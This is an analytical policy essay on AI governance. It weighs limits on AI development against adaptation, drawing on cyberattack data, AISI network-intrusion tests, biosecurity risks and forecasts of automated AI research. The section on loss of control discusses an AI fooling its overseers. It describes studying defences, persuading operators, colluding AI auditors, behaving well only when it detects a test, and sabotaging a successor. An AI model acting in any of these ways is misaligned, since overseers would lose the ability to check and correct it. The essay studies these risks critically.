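In the last row, surprisingly, the buffer shrinks from eight months to five if the leading developer trains its model three months late and the others carry on. Hospitals that wait to see the capability before acting then have less time to prepare. If the leader instead finishes the model on schedule and delays only its release, it can warn hospitals straight away. Slowing the leader shortens the buffer less if the others depend on distilling its models.

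Staged access delays attackers and lets vetted defenders use the new model to find flaws in their own systems. But one developer can delay wide access only until a competitor releases a similar model.

Shortening the gap helps more than the table suggests, because hospitals don't all become safe on the same day. If 1,000 hospitals finish the work at a steady rate over 12 months and wide access comes in month eight, about 333 are still unprotected at that point, and their remaining exposure adds up to about 667 hospital-months. If wide access comes in month 11, the total falls to 42. With a 2% monthly chance of a break-in at each unprotected hospital, the expected number of break-ins falls from 13 to less than one. The last hospitals to finish are likely to be the poorest, and any that never finish stay exposed indefinitely.

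Buffers can also overlap. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every four months, each needs a year of defensive work, and the available staff can handle one at a time. After three years, nine capabilities have appeared and defenders have dealt with three. Staged access would delay each threat, but stopping the backlog from growing would take more staff or slower development. Toner is pessimistic about this kind of world, in which several new threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil.

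### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cybersecurity is the best current test of whether defenders can keep up. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the following months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

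Two months later, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). The daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest.

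Most of the attackers the NCSC describes did not need a frontier model. They used software that security professionals had written to test defences, and ran it with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. These tools search exhaustively, learn quickly from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

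The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI had made it easy to look for weaknesses that attackers used to overlook. This suggests that defences work well but that people are slow to install them. Many organisations had years to remove old passwords and patch known flaws and didn't, so another eight months of buffer might have made little difference to them.

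Critics and supporters of adaptation also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Reliability probably matters more for defence because mistakes there do more harm to the side that makes them. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with few consequences, but a hospital's defensive agent could stop an operation by disconnecting the wrong machine.

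Kapoor and Narayanan's example of fuzzers supports the opposite view, because these automated flaw-finding tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers. Both views can be right, because they concern different defenders. A software company can find and fix flaws in its own code before release, but a hospital has to wait for a patch and then install it. The patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. If they need a day to turn it into an attack, a hospital that installs the patch within hours is safe, while one that takes 30 days is exposed for 29. AI that is better at finding flaws leads to more patches, and so to more of these periods of exposure.

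### The Zero Energy test

Good security practice may not be enough against stronger models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first success on an earlier test network, which was small and weakly defended and had a planted route for models to find.

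Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, the one in the headline, took just over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

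Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team was watching it. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than the test measured.

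The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these conditions, because human defenders might have spotted the activity and stopped it. But they would have had to act quickly. If a company's security staff work only from nine to six, its network goes unwatched for 15 hours overnight, nearly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

This result is in some tension with the NCSC's claim about good practice, since Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices and still fell in all 23 completed Astra runs. The claim describes attackers with cheap tools, while AISI tested frontier models. But if open-weight models stay six to nine months behind, attackers could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between about May and August 2027 and remove any safeguards. At the test's median cost, trying to attack 100 networks would cost about $17,000.

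Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of "hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. The NCSC called AISI's result "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. That is sound advice for a bank, but the advice on patching doesn't help a water company whose control systems can't be patched.

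### A fast response to a broken signature scheme

Defenders can respond quickly when nobody depends on the system they have to fix. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

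Halving a key's strength cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. If an attack halved the strength of a 128-bit key, breaking the key would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). They could do this because nobody had deployed it. If HAWK had already been protecting software updates for millions of cars and medical devices, manufacturers would have needed a replacement and a safe way to deliver it, and some older devices might never have received it.

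HAWK is therefore weak evidence that society can repair established systems quickly, but it is a good reason to test new ones by attacking them with frontier AI before anyone relies on them. A government could require such tests before it buys a voting machine or approves a standard. A test like the one on HAWK would cost about $100,000, much less than replacing a system already in use.

### Harms that allow no second attempt

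In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the idea that society can adapt to AI as it has to earlier technologies, because some harms can't be reversed. A hospital can often recover from a cyberattack by restoring its computers from backups, but deaths in a pandemic are permanent, and a single case could be enough to cause such harm. oliviahelens considers engineered pathogens the most concrete danger because they don't require AI to act on its own, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies may survive the criticism.

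The objection implies that a success rate high enough for one threat may be too low for another. A filter that stops 99% of fraudulent emails is excellent. But if biological defences stopped 99% of serious attempts, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded.

Attackers also face physical obstacles, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's main reply. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each of three steps: designing a pathogen, getting the materials, and producing and releasing it. The chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If AI raised the chance of a successful design to 90%, the total would rise ninefold to 0.9%, but the other two steps would still stop most attempts. Screening and other controls would have to cut the chance of getting the materials from 10% to about 1% to bring the total back to 0.1%.

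These obstacles matter more now that capable models can run on an attacker's own hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that this makes it impossible to detect weapons-related misuse through the developer or to enforce safeguards. A company that sells DNA can still examine an order without knowing which model, if any, the buyer used. The case for relying on such obstacles is weaker if AI also helps with the practical work, such as by correcting a novice's laboratory technique, because one tool would then weaken several barriers at once.

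Recovery is slower in biology than in computing. Once engineers have written a patch, they can distribute it worldwide in minutes. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and factories then had to make billions of doses. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become more than 1.6 million in 14 weeks. Measures that work against an unknown pathogen, such as protective equipment and clean indoor air, therefore have to be in place before an outbreak.

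Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun. In early 2025 OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. An eight-month buffer that began then would have run out before the end of 2025. Nobody can measure the buffer precisely, and a model's ability to help with an attack doesn't mean that anyone will attempt one, but governments have little reason to postpone spending on these defences until the threat is clearer.

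Slower harms can be hard to reverse too. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a major labour market disruption that leads to mass dissatisfaction and then instability. Helping workers early might be much easier than repairing a society after its politics has broken down. People see such harms coming, so the main difficulty is getting institutions to act in time.

### AI that people cannot control

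The adaptation buffer offers little protection against loss of control. A criminal has to wait until a capability spreads, but a dangerous AI could cause harm as soon as its developer starts using it internally. Toner excludes this risk from the argument and is much less hopeful about adapting to it, because people have no experience with machines smarter and more capable than they are.

Such an adversary could also do more than a hacker to get past the defences. It might study them, persuade the people who operate them or find weaknesses that its makers had never considered. People would probably want AI to help them watch it. Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI could produce work and records too complex for people to check alone, which would lead people to rely on AI auditors. If those auditors were also untrustworthy, a human supervisor might see nothing wrong in the documents and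 approve a dangerous decision.

oliviahelens takes a warning from chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of people and computers could still beat computers playing alone. By around 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. If the same happened in security, a rule that a person must approve each important action would provide little protection, because the person could no longer tell a good action from a bad one.

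The chess comparison has limits because chess players start with equal forces and must follow the rules, whereas people can deny an AI access to money, machinery and networks. No attacker, however intelligent, can hack a purely manual valve. Such barriers could make a takeover slower and easier to notice, though an AI could still persuade someone to turn the valve. These barriers become less useful as companies put AI in control of more equipment.

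Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. oliviahelens objects that the US armed forces already use AI widely, and that developers in a race have reasons to accept errors. An AI could also behave well in a trial because it recognised that it was being tested. This premise is therefore weak for current agents, which people can often detect and shut down, but strong for AI far more capable than its overseers. How soon such AI might arrive is a separate question. Defences built for ordinary attackers would still be useful in the meantime, but it would be reckless to use them to justify building such AI.

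### Limits on spread fail too

Defenders of adaptation point out that restricting access to AI models can also fail. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to selected researchers. Small teams with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and some developers release models without any. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could undermine a policy based on restricting access. The damage would be greater if the government had neglected resilience in the meantime.

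Safeguards on closed models have improved, but they still seem better at slowing attackers down than at keeping them out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk.

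Restrictions can also weaken defence. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. Strict controls on AI that finds software flaws could similarly keep it from a small hospital while a well-funded foreign intelligence agency built its own.

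The argument that institutions slow everyone down is less convincing for attackers. A criminal gang doesn't need procurement approval or safety certification. It still has to choose targets, collect money and avoid arrest, but AI can help with the first two. Physical bottlenecks are more likely to slow attackers seeking biological weapons than institutional bottlenecks are to slow hackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, resilience should be the urgent priority. Their conclusion is right, but they understate the value of those months. In the hospital example, three extra months cut the expected number of break-ins from 13 to less than one, provided the hospitals kept working on their defences throughout.

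## How uncertainty bears on the choice

A few extra months can prevent a lot of harm if defenders are nearly ready, but they may do little good if AI is about to take over AI research. The choice among the three options depends on several things that nobody yet knows:

- how soon AI can replace AI researchers
- how hard alignment is
- whether frontier work will keep needing huge amounts of compute
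- whether rivals will agree to limits and keep to them

Rapid automation of research would leave institutions little time to adapt, which strengthens the case for limits. Racing is less dangerous if alignment is easy, but if alignment is very hard, racing harms even the winner. Limiting compute works only while developers need a lot of it.

### When AI might replace AI researchers

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this they inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup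 by November below 4%. Simple extrapolations from the new evidence mostly gave arrival dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates, but for a different event. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records.

| | Lifland and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
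|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | 10 November 2026 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Event | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | It happens before 2100 |
| Central date | 2027 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

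Strictly, the panel estimated when most of its members would agree that such AI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, and the same calculation for 2050 gives roughly 40%.

Both groups could be right, because they forecast different events. A company could automate its research next year even if no product on sale matched the best lawyers, accountants and teachers for decades. However, Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the panel's estimate of 20% by 2039, unless the AI stays inside a company or costs too much to run.

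The panel has already underestimated the pace of AI progress on one short-range question. Its median forecasts for the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Even so, the experts gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture.

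But the AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November, the speed-up from AI appeared to be five months ahead of AI 2027.

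The November forecast deserves more weight on the automation of AI research because it addresses that question directly and uses newer evidence. But it depends heavily on one estimate of one company's progress, which METR thought could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Governments should treat 2027 as a serious possibility without basing all their plans on it.

### Matching strategies to conditions

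One analysis compares three strategies under different combinations of timing and alignment difficulty. In cooperative development, several companies and countries build advanced AI while giving priority to defensive technology, with rules where necessary. This is close to a broad societal response with some limits. In strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build advanced AI first, as in a state-led race. Under a global moratorium, development stops temporarily.

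In the table, alignment is "easy" if today's training methods are good enough, "moderate" if experimental methods such as inspecting a model's internal workings would be enough, and "very hard" if developers need fundamentally new methods or if no method would work. The table simplifies the results.

| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
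| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium, at least if AI is less than ten years away |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

With more than 20 years, researchers might solve even very hard alignment problems, and countries would have time to build defences and institutions. If there is less time and alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins the race. A moratorium may make sense even if alignment is easy, since criminals and armies could misuse obedient AI before anyone had adapted.

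The comparison assumes that all three strategies are feasible and equally attractive before timing and alignment are considered. In practice, a moratorium is hardest to negotiate when time is shortest, which is also when it would be most useful. A badly enforced moratorium could be worse than none if it slowed only the careful developers.

Caleb Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* gives more specific conditions for two strategies to work. Dominance by one country requires a large lead or AI that is easy to control, so that the leader has time to make its systems safe. A pause requires progress slow enough for governments to react before a catastrophe, but fast enough that people become alarmed rather than getting used to each small change.

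The November forecast puts the world in the top row. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. They also expect that China could probably steal its training recipe, and perhaps its weights. If they are right about theft, strategic advantage is a poor choice even with moderate alignment, because the winner would soon lose its lead.

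### Compute and rivals

Larsen estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would slow an intelligence explosion (the rapid progress expected once AI automates AI research) by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how quickly better methods are improving AI today. If frontier research needs less compute, such cuts will achieve less and governments will have to rely more on defences.

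Rivals' willingness to reach an agreement depends partly on what they expect from AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, says many leaders of frontier companies think progress from scaling will continue, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Some researchers expect bottlenecks instead. A government that shares their view has little reason to accept intrusive inspections now, though it may change its mind after a serious incident. American and Chinese policy documents already have some common ground on risks, but letting a rival inspect data centres is much harder than agreeing that a danger exists.

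### A decision table

Suppose a government must choose one option before it knows whether defences against dangerous AI will arrive in time. The losses in this table are invented, and lower numbers are better.

| Option | Loss if defences arrive in time | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted scaling | 1 | 20 |
| Broad societal response | 2 | 12 |
| Governed development | 5 | 6 |

If p is the probability that defences come too late, the expected losses are 1 + 19p for unrestricted scaling, 2 + 10p for a societal response and 5 + p for governed development. Unrestricted scaling is best when p is below 11%, a societal response from 11% to 33%, and governed development above 33%. At 20% the expected losses are 4.8, 4 and 5.2 respectively, so small disagreements about the harms could easily change the ranking.

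Governed development does well at high values of p only because its loss when defences are late is low. If a rival secretly broke the limits, that loss might rise from 6 to 12. At 12, governed development is never strictly the best option, and it ties with a societal response only when p is 100%. If there is an even chance of a secret breach, the expected loss is 9, and governed development is best when p is above 50% instead of above 33%. Someone can therefore think that AI is very dangerous and still oppose limits, if they expect rivals to break them without being caught.

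The choice of strategy also affects p. A societal response is meant to get defences ready sooner, and if it cut p from 40% to 25%, its expected loss would be 4.5. Governed development would have a higher expected loss, 5, even if its limits guaranteed that defences would arrive in time.

In the table, catastrophe is also only moderately worse than other harms. If the 20 became 1,000 and nothing else changed, unrestricted scaling would be best only when p was below about 0.1%. And p differs between threats, because a bank can update its email filters much faster than a country can build vaccine factories. Tighter limits in the fields where defences take longest to build therefore make more sense than a single choice for all of AI.

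Most importantly, governments can combine the options. Suppose that short limits plus well-funded defences would lose 4 if the defences arrived in time and 5 if they didn't. This package would lose less than governed development alone at every value of p, and less than a societal response alone whenever p was above 22%. The example illustrates why someone who rejects a long slowdown might accept a short one that comes with money for hospitals, but it doesn't prove that such a package exists.

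A government that cannot agree on p can still test its plans. Sullivan and Feldman recommend in Foreign Affairs that policymakers choose a base case and then stress-test policies against more dangerous alternatives, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international-affairs observatory. With a base case of 20%, a societal response has the lowest expected loss in the table. At 50%, however, its expected loss would be 7, compared with 5.5 for governed development, so the government would want a way to switch.

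### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to switch to competent regulation once it is clearly necessary. The proposal assumes that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that its effects are deeply uncertain. It also assumes that AI's military importance will make some government oversight inevitable, and that building the capacity to govern AI will take years.

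The preparations include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government tests before release, better security for model weights and a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. The "radical" part is that Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and effort, because even a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost.

They also want an agency to define which models count as frontier, so that the definition can change quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Winter and Bullock point out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a state-of-the-art model a few months later that had apparently cost less than $6 million.

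One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can oversee the officials, and that powers to gather information and hire experts are hard to abuse. Their reply is mostly persuasive for hiring. Confidential reports are riskier, because they could concentrate power further unless legislators could see them too.

The more serious weakness is that warnings may come late. The decision table can be extended to a government that relies on a societal response but also builds regulatory capacity, which adds 0.5 to its losses. If it gets a warning in time, it switches to governed development and loses 6 instead of 12. When p is a third, the capacity is worth building if a timely warning is more than 25% likely, a low enough threshold to be a good argument for starting.

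But preparing to regulate also has to be better than regulating now. When p is 50%, immediate limits have an expected loss of 5.5, and preparing and waiting has a lower one only if a timely warning is more than two-thirds likely. Winter and Bullock would reasonably reply that early rules might be badly designed and cause much larger losses than the table assumes. But inspectors will learn things from enforcing modest rules today that they cannot learn in training.

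Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They published their essay in April, before the AI Futures Project's sharpest change of forecast. A three-year hiring and testing programme that began in January 2027 would finish at least two years after the date Lifland and colleagues now consider likely. The first clear warning might also come from a model that only its developer could see.

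A legislature could save time by deciding in advance what would trigger a limit. For example, it could require companies to stop using a model for AI research if outside testers found that it had tried to sabotage its successor. Officials would still need to trust the test, but they would not have to start drafting a law after a model failed it.

Even people who want stricter rules have reason to support the preparations. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance in the near future, and any such treaty would need trained inspectors and secure ways to share information anyway.

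### The AI trilemma

Even a government with good forecasts would have to choose between competing goals. In *The AI Trilemma*, a February 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, Sebastian Elbaum and Sebastian Mallaby describe a conflict between national, economic and societal security. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Mallaby says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, keep innovation alive and calm an anxious public, and argues that piecemeal measures cannot achieve all three.

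Unrestricted scaling helps companies grow and may preserve the American lead in AI, but it leaves the public exposed to accidents and misuse. Strict limits protect the public but somewhat reduce growth and, if China does not slow down, the American lead. A societal response avoids slowing companies but needs tax money, and the public may not feel safer for years.

Part of the trilemma comes from the disagreement about timing. The conflict is less severe if Mallaby is right about what he calls the "singularity delusion". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects institutions to adopt AI slowly, so he thinks other countries could probably catch up with the first to build superintelligence. In that case the United States could give up a few months at the frontier for safety and make up for them by using AI well. If AI research is about to be automated, those months could be much more valuable.

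Mallaby suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilising, since the only country to drop atomic bombs did so while it had a monopoly on them. But this is one case, and the Cold War had several dangerous false alarms after that monopoly ended.

McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, wants to pursue all three goals through safety rules at home, broad sharing of the economic gains and the largest possible lead over China. He expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election and thinks time to design it calmly is running out. His programme is fairly coherent, because export controls could make up for some of the lead lost to safety rules. But it would make an agreement with China harder to reach, since Chinese officials could see the push for a lead as racing.

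### Combinations and the order of steps

Limits and defences complement each other most, because the delay from limits is more valuable when hospitals use it to install protection. Expert staff and audited compute records are useful in almost any plan.

Some plans use one option as a stage of another. Parikh suggests a pause as a bridge to international standards, or a joint AI project among countries that are already ahead. Kokotajlo now wishes Plan A had started with American regulation. Larsen thinks that in that case other countries might regulate their own companies, which would make a treaty unnecessary. If they didn't, the United States could still seek a treaty, though it would have lost some of its lead by then.

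In other combinations, one strategy makes another harder. A government that races for dominance will spend years destroying its rivals' trust, which it may need later if alignment turns out to be harder than it expected. Larsen's ratio also gives a rough estimate of the danger Davidson sees in letting chips pile up under Plan A. If the ratio holds when compute increases, ten times as many research chips would shorten an intelligence explosion after the agreement broke down from one year to about two months.

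The order matters even when two steps are compatible.

| Do this earlier | Do this later | What happens in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Set up independent audits of compute | Cap research compute | Companies do the accounting for their own limit |
| Fund people to install repairs | Give defenders early access to a model that finds flaws | Defenders get a long list of flaws they cannot fix |
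| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Publish its weights | Nobody can withdraw a model that fails |
| Register new chips | Negotiate verified limits | Inspectors have to search for chips that owners have already moved or hidden |
| Pass federal rules | Override state laws on the same subject | Companies may face no specific rules for years |

In 2025, Congress nearly made the last mistake when a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal framework to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock support federal rules in principle, but would override state laws only after deciding what should replace them.

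Governments should usually take reversible steps, such as a reporting requirement or a short waiting period, before irreversible ones. But delaying action can also be irreversible if a company automates AI research in the meantime. Governments should therefore start early on the steps that take longest, such as training inspectors and making protective equipment, even before they decide how strictly to limit AI. A short waiting period could start much sooner and give those projects more time to finish.
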